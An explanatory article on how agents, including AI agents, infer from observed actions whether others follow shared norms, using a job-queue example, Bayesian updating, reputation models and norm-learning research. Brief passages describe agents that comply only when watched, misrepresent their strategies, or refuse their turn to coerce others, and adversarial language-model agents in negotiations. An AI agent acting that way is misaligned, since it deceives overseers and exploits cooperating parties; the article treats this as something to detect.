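# Inferring whether other AI agents follow shared norms from what they do

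## What does it mean to infer that another agent follows a shared norm?

Inferring norm compliance means judging from another agent's actions whether it follows a rule that a group shares. An agent here is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a robot, a ship's autopilot, a trading program or a language model with access to tools. Agents that share a road, a computing queue or a market rarely have a referee for each encounter, so they rely on rules about who goes first and who keeps clear. Such a rule helps an agent only if the other agent follows it too, and because neither can look inside the other to check, each can only watch what the other does.

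*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on cooperation among machines and people, gives an everyday example. A driver waiting for a parked car to pull out is blocking the cars behind. The driver would let them pass, but not if one of them is going to take the space. To decide, the driver has to judge a stranger from a few seconds of behaviour. Below, the observer is the agent that judges, and the counterpart is the agent whose compliance it judges.

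### Norms, conventions and compliance

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform (or not to perform) an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others do too. The demand separates norms from popular tastes. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but they expect one another to line up for the coffee. Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition because a community might maintain a norm without it. Dafoe and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for patterns that social reward and sanction reinforce. The broader sense is more useful to an observer. In that sense, a norm is a rule for action in a given situation that members of a group mostly follow and expect one another to follow.

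A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem where another rule would have worked as well. In a coordination problem, several agents each choose an action, the outcome depends on all their choices together, and more than one combination would work. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right. *Convention for One* (2026) describes David Lewis's account of convention, given in *Convention* (1969), as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

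The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the five clauses of Lewis's definition. A regularity is a convention in a population if (1) everyone conforms to it, (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform, (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, (4) everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided at least all but one do, and (5) everyone would have preferred that everyone conform to some rival regularity, provided at least all but one conformed to that instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An observer needs Lewis's final version, which allows occasional exceptions, because real agents sometimes make mistakes.

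The five clauses don't mention demands, so counting conventions as norms requires a further step. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms because people reproach or distrust someone who deviates, whom they see as acting against both his own preferences and theirs. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since rational agents could coordinate perfectly well without regarding the pattern as binding. For example, a program that yields because it benefits from yielding, and would stop as soon as it no longer benefited, can take part in a Lewisian convention without recognising any obligation.

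An agent complies with a norm if it acts as the norm requires in the situations the norm covers, apart from occasional slips. Malle and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent complies only if it knows that others follow and demand the norm, and tries to follow it for that reason. Observed actions are direct evidence about compliance in the first, behavioural sense, but inferring an agent's reasons from them requires further assumptions.

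### A job queue with one rule

Suppose two agents share a queue for a single processor. When both want the next slot, the one that ran most recently yields. Running while the other waits is worth 2 to an agent, and waiting while the other runs is worth 1. If both claim the slot, the queue jams, and if both wait, the slot goes unused. Each agent gets 0 in either case.

These payoffs match a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Telephone Tag. A call drops, and each party would rather the other paid to ring back, but would sooner pay than not talk at all. Lewis used a version in which neither party much minds who rings. He pointed out that when one rings and the other waits, they can be described as doing different things or, if both follow the rule "call back if and only if one is the original caller", as doing the same thing. The rule "run if and only if the other ran last"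 works the same way in the queue. It is also a convention, because a different rule, such as having the job that arrived later yield, would have prevented jams equally well.

Here, a contest means that both agents want the slot and the counterpart ran last, so the norm requires the counterpart to yield. A compliant agent yields in 95% of contests and fails to yield by mistake in the other 5%, perhaps because a message arrived late or its record of who ran last was out of date. A non-compliant agent yields in 60% of contests.

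An agent may refuse to yield, even though a jam has a payoff of 0 and yielding has a payoff of 1, because the observer might back down, which would raise the agent's payoff to 2. Dafoe and colleagues describe the same incentive in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If one driver can credibly commit to driving straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. An agent that refuses often enough may train its neighbour to stop claiming the neighbour's assigned slots. The convention lasts only while each side expects the other to insist on its turn.

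### What the norm is, whether the counterpart complies, and why

An observer can be unsure what the norm is, whether the other agent complies with it, or why that agent behaves as it does. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

The rules "the one that ran last yields" and "the one with the longer job yields" call for the same action in many contests, so an agent's behavior often doesn't show which one it follows. When the rules call for different actions, an observer that assumes the wrong one will mistake compliance for a violation. Learning the norm from scratch is therefore harder than the problem in the queue, where both agents know the rule.

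An observer who knows the norm must still infer whether a particular counterpart follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a simple version of this problem, drawn from the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. A player meets an unknown opponent once, in a game where each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. She knows that a norm of cooperation exists and that people generally follow it, but not whether this opponent does, so she assigns a probability p that he is a norm-follower. In the queue, the same two agents meet repeatedly, so the observer can revise its initial p as each contest adds evidence.

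The reasons behind the behaviour are harder to infer, since an action can accord with a norm that did nothing to cause it. Malle and colleagues observe that on a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the standing in line is guided by a norm. As clues for telling the two apart, they suggest that norm-guided behaviour tends to be uniform, often benefits other people, and often requires the agent to give something up, as when someone waits in line but would rather be served at once. The last clue is weaker for conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its article on social norms, following a convention is in an agent's immediate interest once others follow it, so conformity is little evidence of whether the agent recognises a duty.

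A counterpart in the queue might yield in 95% of contests without holding any rule about yielding. If it has to write its results to disk after every job, its claim on the next slot will nearly always arrive late, and the other agent will go first. With a faster disk, it would stop yielding. The difference between this agent and a rule-follower doesn't matter to an observer planning the next hour, but it does matter to one that is about to share new hardware with the agent. Past behavior is a similarly poor guide to later behavior when a counterpart yields only because someone is watching.

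Some compliance also leaves no trace. Malle and colleagues point out that when people obey a prohibition, there is typically no behaviour to observe. Agents can also avoid the situations that a norm covers. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. The sharing norm shaped what they did, but a visitor counting acts of sharing would have found few. Similarly, an agent in the queue that never asks for a slot straight after running never enters a contest, so the observer has nothing to record about it, however long they work together.

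Dafoe and colleagues call it "generally implausible" to understand an agent's strategy well enough from behaviour alone, because most games have too many possible strategies to search, and because agents' strategies can't be observed and agents may have reason to misrepresent them. The number of strategies is less of a problem when the question is about one norm, since the observer of the queue only needs to know how often the counterpart yields in one kind of situation. Misrepresentation is just as much of a problem for one norm as for a whole strategy.

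### The inference in symbols

In contest t (t = 1, 2, 3, …), the counterpart takes an action aₜ, either "yield" or "refuse". The history hₜ is everything recorded before that contest, including who ran when and what each agent did. A policy π is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h.

The history belongs in the formula because compliance can depend on it. On Bicchieri's account people conform to a norm on condition that they expect others to, so a counterpart that has yielded faithfully may stop once the observer stops. The plain version of the queue leaves this out. Its policy for compliance, π₀, and its policy for non-compliance, π₁, give the same probabilities in every contest:

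π₀(yield | h) = 0.95 and π₀(refuse | h) = 0.05

π₁(yield | h) = 0.60 and π₁(refuse | h) = 0.40

Modeling non-compliance as a single policy is a simplification. Another agent might refuse to yield at random, refuse only when its own job is urgent, or yield a hundred times and never again. Each of these behaviors needs its own policy, and nobody can list them all. Compliance is more definite, so it is the natural null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject.

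The likelihood ratio, π₁(a | h) / π₀(a | h), measures how strongly an action counts for or against compliance. It divides the action's probability if the counterpart does not comply by its probability if the counterpart does. For a refusal the ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so a refusal is eight times as probable from a counterpart that does not comply. For a yield it is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, which favours compliance by a factor of only 1.6. Refusals are stronger evidence than yields because compliant agents seldom refuse, while both kinds of agent yield most of the time.

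A single refusal would prove non-compliance only if compliant agents never slipped, so that π₀(refuse | h) was zero. With a slip rate of 5% and independent slips, a compliant agent has a 40% chance of refusing at least once in ten contests. Repeated refusals can make slips a far-fetched explanation, but they can't rule it out, because any finite run of refusals has a nonzero probability under π₀.

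### Two errors and what they cost

A false alarm is rejecting compliance when the counterpart complies. A missed violation is failing to reject compliance when the counterpart does not comply. Suppose the observer watches ten contests and rejects compliance if it counts at least some fixed number of refusals. Again taking the contests as independent, the error rates follow from the binomial formula:

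| Refusals needed to reject, out of ten contests | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 17% |

A stricter threshold protects compliant agents and lets more violators through. Where to set it depends on what each error costs.

After a false alarm, the observer may stop yielding when its own turn comes to yield. The counterpart, which had only made a mistake, now faces a real violation and has grounds to retaliate. Both then claim every slot, the queue jams, and a pair that used to earn a combined 3 per slot earns nothing. The damage need not last, because a forgiving strategy, which cooperates again as soon as the other side does, can restore cooperation after a mistake, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. The harm also depends on the response. A false alarm does less harm if it only prompts a closer look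 at the logs than if it bars the counterpart from the queue.

An observer that misses a violation loses slots. If it keeps claiming the turns it is due, its average payoff per contest is 1.9 against a compliant counterpart (2 × 0.95) and 1.2 against a non-compliant one (2 × 0.60). In a larger group, the harm can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an honest community that a large band of thieves enters. Over time, people stop expecting honesty, and those who were honest because others were no longer have a reason to be.

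More evidence reduces both errors. If the observer watches twenty contests and judges the counterpart non-compliant when it sees four or more refusals, each error rate falls to about 1.6%. But by then a non-compliant counterpart has refused eight times on average, and the observer has lost those slots. An observer with a job due tonight may not see twenty contests before it must choose between relying on the queue and paying for another machine. If it sees only five, it can reject compliance at the first refusal and accept a 23% chance of a false alarm, or wait for a second refusal and miss a violator about one time in three.

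## How does an agent compute the probability that a counterpart complies?

The observer in the job queue begins with some probability that the counterpart complies and revises it after every contest. Bayes' rule fixes the size of each revision. Write C for compliance, with policy π₀, and N for non-compliance, with policy π₁. If the counterpart takes action a after history h, then

P(C | h, a) = π₀(a | h) × P(C | h) / P(a | h)

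P(N | h, a) = π₁(a | h) × P(N | h) / P(a | h)

The denominator, the overall probability of the action, is the same in both lines. Dividing one line by the other removes it and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(C | h, a) / P(N | h, a) = [P(C | h) / P(N | h)] × [π₀(a | h) / π₁(a | h)]

The new odds of compliance are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed action if the counterpart complies divided by its probability if the counterpart does not. A yield therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.58, and a refusal divides them by 8. Filters that track ships and cars apply the same update to positions and speeds.

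Suppose the observer starts with a 0.8 probability that the counterpart complies, or odds of 4 to 1, and then sees five yields and one refusal. The odds become 4 × 1.58⁵ × 1/8, or about 5 to 1, and the posterior is about 0.83. Five yields alone would have raised it to 0.98. Each yield adds 0.46 to the natural log of the odds and each refusal subtracts 2.08, so one refusal cancels about four and a half yields. The order makes no difference here, because each policy's probabilities are the same in every contest.

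The posterior matters when the observer has an alternative to the queue. Its average payoff from claiming its turn is 1.9 if the counterpart complies and 1.2 if it doesn't, so with posterior p the observer expects 1.2 + 0.7p. If renting another machine is worth 1.5, the queue is better when p is above 0.43.

### Where the likelihoods come from

So far, we have assumed the 95% and the 60%. An observer could estimate them by counting what other agents did in similar contests, but counts don't help in a situation that nobody has recorded. A more general method is to treat the counterpart as a noisy planner, an agent that usually, but not always, picks the action that serves it best. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to simulated cooks that share a kitchen without talking. For each sub-task a teammate might be doing, a cook works out how useful each action would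 be and assumes the teammate is more likely to take the more useful ones. This is called inverse planning because the cook runs a planner to explain another agent's actions.

The usual formula is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). When β is 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. With two actions and β set to 1, the rule becomes

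P(yield) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c))

where b is the counterpart's net benefit from yielding and c is the penalty it attaches to breaking the norm. An agent that gives the norm no weight has c = 0.

The net benefit depends on what the counterpart expects. If it thinks the observer will claim the slot just over 80% of the time, yielding earns it about 0.80 on average and refusing earns it about 0.39. The formula converts the difference of 0.41 into a 60% chance of yielding. Adding a penalty of 2.54 for refusing raises the chance to 95%. The two policies therefore differ only in the weight on the norm. The formula doesn't distinguish whether that weight comes from a programmer's instruction or from fear of retaliation.

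*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes simulated agents that gather apples, clean a river and pay one another. Each agent subtracts a penalty from its reward each time it violates a norm. An agent watching the others uses the softmax rule to compute how probable their actions would be if a given norm were in force.

People seem to separate interest from obligation in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans illustrated stories about a diner who might return a tray and a pedestrian who might drop litter. Participants thought the diner was more likely to return the tray if a norm existed, whether or not he wanted to. In the litter story, models that included both desires and norms correlated with participants' inferences at 0.83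 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. The tray story separated the models less clearly, since the desire-only model reached 0.94, as high as one of the combined models. Participants also believed that a norm changes what people want, whereas the formula above treats b and c as independent.

The formula contains only the sum of b and c, so a counterpart with a benefit of 0.41 and a penalty of 2.54 behaves exactly like one with a benefit of 2.95 and no regard for the norm. An observer that doesn't know the counterpart's interests can't recover the penalty from these contests, however many it watches. But it can compare them with contests where the observer ran last, in which the norm allows the counterpart to claim the slot. A counterpart that yields there too probably has some other reason for yielding. This comparison fails for the counterpart whose slow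 disk delays its claims, because the delay occurs only after the counterpart has run, which is also when the norm requires it to yield.

A planner model also needs to represent what the counterpart is able to do. One norm in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation obliged farmers to pay their cleaners, which meant running after a cleaner to hand over apples, and farmers often failed to do this. After 300 time steps, the learning agent gave this norm an average probability of 0.4, although the experienced agents all held it. The learner often took the failures as a sign that the norm did not exist.

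### Which contests are informative

The same model shows that some contests carry far more evidence than others. Suppose the counterpart's next job needs the output of the observer's job, so that yielding is worth 4 more to it than refusing. Nearly any agent would yield. Now suppose that the counterpart has a deadline and loses 3 by yielding. With the penalty still at 2.54, the formula gives these figures:

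| Net benefit of yielding | Yields without the penalty | Yields with the penalty | Ratio for a yield | Ratio for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.02 | 1/12 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 95% | 1.58 | 1/8 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 39% | 8.2 | 1/1.6 |

If the observer's prior probability of compliance is 0.8, a yield in the first row leaves it at 0.80, while a yield in the last row raises it to 0.97. A long record of yields can therefore provide almost no evidence of compliance if yielding was always in the counterpart's own interest. A refusal in the first row would be strong evidence of non-compliance, but even a non-compliant agent refuses there only about once in 56 contests. In this model, no single action can multiply or divide the odds of compliance by more than e^2.54, or about 12.7.

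Oldenburg and Tan's learner could infer a norm from behaviour that had another explanation. It sometimes concluded that a norm forbade moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty, though no such norm existed. Other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got that dirty, and the learner hardly ever saw anyone move in that state. The paper calls such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

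The last row of the table also depends on how the observer defines compliance. An agent with a fixed penalty respects the norm only until the temptation is large enough. It yields in just 39% of the costly contests, so its refusals are too frequent to be occasional slips. If the observer instead counts only agents that yield 95% of the time, whatever the stakes, as compliant, a costly yield multiplies the odds of compliance by 20 and a costly refusal divides them by 19. The two definitions give nearly the same results for everyday contests but very different results for a refusal under a deadline, so the observer needs to choose one before it looks at the record.

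### Degrees of compliance

Many counterparts are neither compliant nor non-compliant in the sense of π₀ and π₁. An observer can instead estimate the counterpart's yield rate θ, which lies between 0 and 1. A convenient prior for θ is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. (This β is not the one in the softmax rule.) Each yield adds 1 to α, each refusal adds 1 to β, and the mean estimate of θ is α / (α + β).

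*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed the approach for electronic commerce, where reputation was meant to encourage traders to keep their contracts. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several AI agents maintain together, still uses it. The protocol starts every agent at α = β = 1, which makes all rates equally probable, and takes the mean as the agent's local reputation.

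Starting from α = 1 and β = 1, five yields and one refusal give α = 6 and β = 2. The mean is 0.75, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.9 is 15%. Fifty yields and ten refusals have the same proportions, but they raise the mean to 0.82 and lower that probability to 4%. The observer should therefore keep the whole distribution, since the mean alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

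The Beta model's weakness is that it counts every yield equally. Yielding under a deadline adds 1 to α, and so does yielding with nothing to lose. An agent that yields whenever it has nothing to lose, and never otherwise, can therefore score high if most contests are of that kind. An observer that knows the stakes does better to keep the planner model and spread its prior over the penalty c, so that yields with more at stake move the estimate more.

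### Choosing a prior and pooling evidence

A prior of 0.8 is a claim about agents in general, and would be reasonable if, say, 16 of the last 20 agents in the queue had turned out to comply. The prior also largely determines the estimate early on, when the observer has little other information. Wang and colleagues compared their cooks, whose prior favours divisions of labour that take less time, with cooks that started from a uniform prior and updated in the same way. Pairs with the informed prior finished in 35 time steps on average, compared with 50 for pairs with the uniform prior. Cooks that never updated their beliefs in response to others took 38, so in that kitchen the informed prior saved more time than updating did.

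An agent can derive its prior from experience with other agents by using a hierarchical model, which has one level for the population and one for each individual. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) developed such a model for conversation in *From partners to populations*. A speaker holds beliefs about what words mean to this partner and about what they mean in the community. Each conversation revises both, and the community-level beliefs become the prior for the next stranger. Evidence about one partner therefore partly carries over to others.

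Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier experiments consistent with this account. Speakers who had shortened "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini" over several rounds typically return to longer descriptions with a new listener. In another experiment, people in groups of eight drew pictures for one another in pairs, and their first drawings for each new partner gradually came to resemble the ones that had worked before. The drawing experiment had only four groups, so its result is suggestive at best.

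An observer estimating whether an agent will comply needs to know how much agents vary as well as how often they comply on average, because the variation determines how far one observation should shift the estimate. Suppose agents yield in 80% of contests on average. If most agents are close to that figure, the prior might be a Beta distribution with α = 8 and β = 2, and a single refusal lowers the expected yield rate from 0.80 to 0.73. If most agents either nearly always yield or nearly always refuse, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 fits better, and the same refusal lowers the estimate to 0.40.

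An agent can pool evidence about a norm more easily than evidence about an individual. Tan and Ong point out that a norm applies to everyone in a situation, so several people's actions are evidence of whether it exists, while each person's desires are their own. A newcomer that sees ten strangers yield one after another may learn the rule, but it can predict whether an eleventh will yield only from the population average.

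An observer can also use other agents' reports, but the reporters may be dishonest. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents rate data sources, services and tools after using them. Cairn combines the ratings in a Beta model that gives older ratings less weight, and its designers tested it against simulated lying, collusion and camouflage. *Deliberative Curation* weights each agent's vote by its reputation, which depends partly on how much other trusted agents trust it.

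### When the counterpart changes

The updates above assume that the counterpart's policy stays fixed. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) describe the Beta model as static because it gives each agent one success probability that never changes. This assumption makes the observer slow to detect when an agent behaves well for a long time and then stops. After 100 yields in a row, the observer's odds of compliance are so high that it takes 23 consecutive refusals to bring the posterior below one half.

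*A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists sliding windows and forgetting factors as the methods that trust models still use for changing behaviour. A sliding window drops old interactions, while a forgetting factor gives them less weight as they age. With a factor of 0.9, the observer multiplies its accumulated log evidence by 0.9 before adding the evidence from each new contest, and adds the log of the prior odds separately. A hundred yields then count for no more than ten would without the factor, and three consecutive refusals are enough to take the posterior probability of compliance below one half. The tradeoff is less certainty, since the posterior never rises above 0.997 however long the counterpart keeps yielding.

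How fast an agent should forget old observations depends on how fast its counterparts change. Hawkins and colleagues note that this kind of discounting follows from a model in which a partner's vocabulary drifts, so that it is more alike at neighbouring moments than at distant ones. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports results from repeated negotiations among language-model agents, some of them adversaries. With discount factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 (no forgetting), agents detected adversaries at rates of 86.5%, 89.8%, 91.0% and 89.8%. The misidentification rate fell from 3.9% at 0.5 to 2.0% at both 0.9 and 1.0. These rates were recalculated from logs of negotiations that used a factor of 0.9, so they leave out any effect a different factor would have had on the agents' behaviour. They suggest that very fast forgetting does harm, but the difference between slow forgetting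 and none is small.

### Reasoning about types

An observer can also list several complete policies, called types, that a counterpart might follow. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* traces this idea to game theory and John Harsanyi's 1967 work. For the queue, the list might include π₀, π₁ and a policy of yielding until the observer first breaks the norm. Experts can write the types by hand, or a program can generate them from the rules of the game or learn them from old records.

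Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analysed when this kind of reasoning works. Their agent multiplies each type's prior by the probability that type assigned to each of the counterpart's actions so far, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get the posteriors. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under these posteriors.

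Their main convergence result extends a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. The observer's predictions eventually get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of future play if the counterpart's true type is on the list, every type on the list has a positive prior, and the counterpart never changes type. A type with a prior of zero stays at zero, whatever the counterpart does.

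An observer can predict a counterpart accurately without having identified its type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a player that cooperates as long as the observer does. After the observer defects, the player switches to permanent defection with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An observer that always cooperates sees the same behaviour from both types and predicts it perfectly. In the queue, an observer that always follows the norm may never learn whether the counterpart would forgive a lapse.

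The theorem also fails if the counterpart switches between types. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the counterpart switches between them at random. Once it has played both actions, its history has probability zero under each type, so the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues considered adding the action probabilities over time instead of multiplying them. This learns the right mixture in the example, but they could guarantee that result only if the types, on average, eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop acting at random.

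The two policies in the queue meet neither condition, so the additive rule distinguishes them poorly. Starting from even odds, it would settle at a 61% probability of compliance for a compliant counterpart and 53% for a non-compliant one. The ordinary product, with some forgetting, works better in this case.

Tracking each counterpart separately gives wrong probabilities when their actions are linked. If two agents always take opposite actions, a rule that tracks them separately assigns a quarter of the probability to each of the four combinations, although two of them never occur. Albrecht and colleagues show that tracking the combinations jointly solves this under the same conditions as the additive rule, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two job schedulers that rely on the same faulty clock are also linked, and treating their errors as independent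 would count one fault twice.

An observer's prior can have lasting effects even when the observer soon identifies the counterpart's true type. Albrecht and colleagues ran their agent in 78 two-player games with ten ways of setting the prior. The agent chose among ten types, always including the true one, and often identified it within three to five rounds. Its long-run payoffs still differed significantly between priors, because the prior influenced its first moves and those moves shaped the other player's responses, so play could develop differently under different priors. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes increased it. An observer that begins with too much suspicion might claim slots out of turn and provoke a conditional complier into refusing, which would then seem to confirm the suspicion.

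### A posterior ranks only the hypotheses on the list

All these guarantees assume that the counterpart's true type is among those the observer considers. If it isn't, the outcome depends on which wrong types the observer considers instead. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a player that alternates left, right, left, right, and an observer that must choose the same action as the player once. With one pair of wrong types, the observer succeeds almost at once because the types happen to predict an early move correctly. If it considers only a player that alternates in the opposite order, it picks the wrong side every time and never completes the task.

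The observer can also be confidently wrong. Suppose a counterpart in the queue yields in 85% of contests, so it refuses three times as often as a compliant agent and matches neither π₀ nor π₁. After 170 yields and 30 refusals, an observer that started at 0.8 assigns a probability above 0.999999 to compliance. Yet the chance that a compliant agent would refuse 30 or more times in 200 contests is less than one in a million. The posterior is high because it depends only on how the two policies compare, and the record fits compliance very badly but fits the alternative even worse. With these two policies, the observer will eventually become almost certain that any counterpart yielding in more than about 82% of contests is compliant.

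As Albrecht and colleagues write, posterior beliefs "are no measure of truth". Adding a type that refuses 15% of the time would fix this example, but only an observer that had already thought of such an agent could add it. To detect violations that nobody listed, the observer needs a test that compares the record only with what compliance predicts.

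## What if the observer is unsure what the norm is?

Even a test that compares the record only with what compliance would look like works only if the observer knows what the norm requires. A newcomer to the job queue may not know this. It can see that the other agents take turns somehow, but it has to infer from the same actions both which rule they share and whether each of them follows it.

Suppose the newcomer thinks the rule is probably "the one that ran last yields" but could be "shorter job first", under which the agent with the longer job yields. A compliant counterpart does what the rule requires 95% of the time, whether that means yielding or claiming the slot. A non-compliant counterpart claims the slot 40% of the time, whatever the situation. When both agents want the slot, the counterpart claims it with these probabilities:

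| Situation | Complies with "ran last yields" | Complies with "shorter job first" | Does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart ran last and has the shorter job | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Counterpart ran last and has the longer job | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Observer ran last and counterpart has the longer job | 95% | 5% | 40% |

In the first row, a refusal to yield breaks "ran last yields" but obeys "shorter job first". Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.9 for "ran last yields" and 0.8 for compliance, then sees a refusal. If it were certain of the rule, the probability it assigns to compliance would drop to 0.33. Because it has 10% doubt about the rule, that probability drops only to 0.58, and the probability of "shorter job first" rises from 0.10 to 0.44.

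The observer's beliefs about the norm and about the counterpart's compliance now depend on each other. The counterpart complies with probability 0.33 if the norm is "ran last yields" and 0.90 if it is "shorter job first". The observer should therefore keep a probability for each combination of norm and compliance, because two separate probabilities would not capture this dependence.

The best case to watch next depends on what the observer wants to know. A refusal in the second row breaks both rules, so it would raise the probability of non-compliance from 0.42 to 0.85. The third row is better for identifying the rule. If the counterpart yields there, the probability of "shorter job first" rises to 0.63, and if it claims the slot, that probability falls to 0.10. Either way, the probability of compliance stays between 0.54 and 0.61.

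With several counterparts, the joint posterior over the norm n and each agent's compliance cⱼ is

P(n, c₁, …, cₘ | record) ∝ P(n) × ∏ⱼ P(cⱼ) × P(actions of agent j | n, cⱼ)

The norm appears in every agent's term, so what one agent does changes how the observer should interpret another's actions. If other agents' actions had already raised the probability that the norm is "shorter job first" to 0.9, the refusal in the first row would have increased the probability that this counterpart complies from 0.8 to 0.90.

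### Learning from obedience, violations and sanctions

Early methods for identifying norms each relied on one kind of evidence. Some used whatever tended to precede a sanction, which works only if agents often break the norm. Another used states that agents always reached or always avoided, and its simplest form works only if agents never break the norm. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines both kinds of evidence. Its simulated agents travel between the nodes of a graph, and the candidate norms oblige or forbid them to visit certain nodes, sometimes only after visiting another. For each candidate, the learner tracks the odds that it is a norm, relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms.

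The learner assumes that an agent first decides whether to respect the norm. If it does, it picks at random among the routes that comply. If it doesn't, it picks at random among all the routes, so it may still comply by accident. Suppose there are four routes to a destination and one crosses a bridge that a norm may forbid. If the learner assumes that agents decide to respect the norm 99% of the time, each trip that avoids the bridge multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.33, and each trip across it divides them by 100. One crossing cancels about 16 trips that avoid the bridge. If the learner assumes 70% instead, one crossing cancels only about six.

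Sanctions are much stronger evidence. In the experiments, other agents noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed. They also punished 1% of steps for unrelated reasons. A sanction after a step that a candidate norm forbids therefore multiplies that norm's odds by 98, and a forbidden step that goes unpunished divides them by 50. The learner doesn't know which norm a sanction enforces, so one sanction supports every candidate norm that the step would have violated. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that real sanctions are often ambiguous in the same way.

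Cranefield and colleagues scored the learner on its plans, because different norms can require the same routes. Precision was the share of the learner's plans that complied with the true norms, and recall was the share of all compliant plans that the learner would allow itself. After 20 observations of agents that ignored the norms 1% of the time, precision was 65% and recall 96%. When agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, precision was 67% and recall 85%. About a third of the learner's plans therefore broke a norm in both settings. The older methods had recall of 5% or less in both, though the candidate norms were written in the new method's language, which may have favoured it.

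### Searching through norms that nobody has listed

That method needs a complete list of candidate norms, which had 1,932 entries in its test. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts. Conditions can nest inside one another, so the grammar generates infinitely many norms. The grammar also supplies the prior, which assigns half the probability to "no norm" and less to longer conditions than to shorter ones.

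Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) search explores this space by random steps. The program picks a part of the current norm at random and generates a replacement from the grammar. It is more likely to keep the new norm if that norm has a higher prior or makes the observed behaviour more probable. If the search runs long enough, the share of time it spends on each norm approaches that norm's posterior probability.

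In the test, a simulated robot arm moved five blocks into three zones. The true norm required the robot, after putting a red block in zone 1, to put the next block in zone 2, but allowed square blocks to go in zone 3. Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm from 0 to 55%, with three trials at each level. Once that share reached 25%, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior probability than the true norm. The norm that the search visited most often was still a good guide to behaviour, with precision between 77% and 98% and recall between 88% and 98%.

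However, the searches had not converged. A standard diagnostic, which should fall towards 1 as separate searches come to agree, rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The method found good candidates, but the time it spent on each was therefore not a reliable estimate of that candidate's probability. The observer also knew in advance how often the robot ignored the norm, which is one of the two things joint inference is supposed to estimate.

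### Norms and desires

The observer also doesn't know what the other agent wants. In the study of the diner's tray and the dropped litter, Tan and Ong compared three accounts of how people think norms and desires affect actions. In the first, a norm changes what a person wants and also affects the action directly. In the second, norms and desires affect the action independently. In the third, a norm affects the action only by changing what the person wants.

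Tan and Ong set the probabilities in each model using some participants' ratings of how likely the norms, desires and actions were. They then compared the models' conclusions with those of other participants who had seen what the characters did. Averaged over both stories, the correlations were 0.94, 0.93 and 0.91, too close to show which account is right. As with littering, a model with norms alone did far worse on the tray story, with a correlation of only 0.38.

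The third account did worst on littering. It explained the act mainly by the person's desire to litter, so its estimate of the norm's probability stayed too high. Participants lowered their belief in the norm after seeing someone litter, then raised it again if a bystander asked the person to pick up the paper. A violation that drew a reproach was therefore much weaker evidence against the norm than a violation alone. Many participants were already confident that these familiar norms existed, so the study is less informative about how people learn unfamiliar ones.

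### Assuming that everyone shares the norms

Oldenburg and Tan simplify joint inference by having each agent assume shared normativity, which means that all the others mostly comply with one set of norms while pursuing their own interests. The learner then doesn't have to estimate a separate compliance probability for each other agent, and it can pool everyone's actions as evidence about the norms.

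The learner simplifies the calculation in two more ways. First, it assumes the other agents know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to model their beliefs. Second, because the 68 candidate norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, too many to compare, it applies Bayes' rule to each norm separately, as if no other norm were in force. It uses the softmax rule to calculate the likelihoods.

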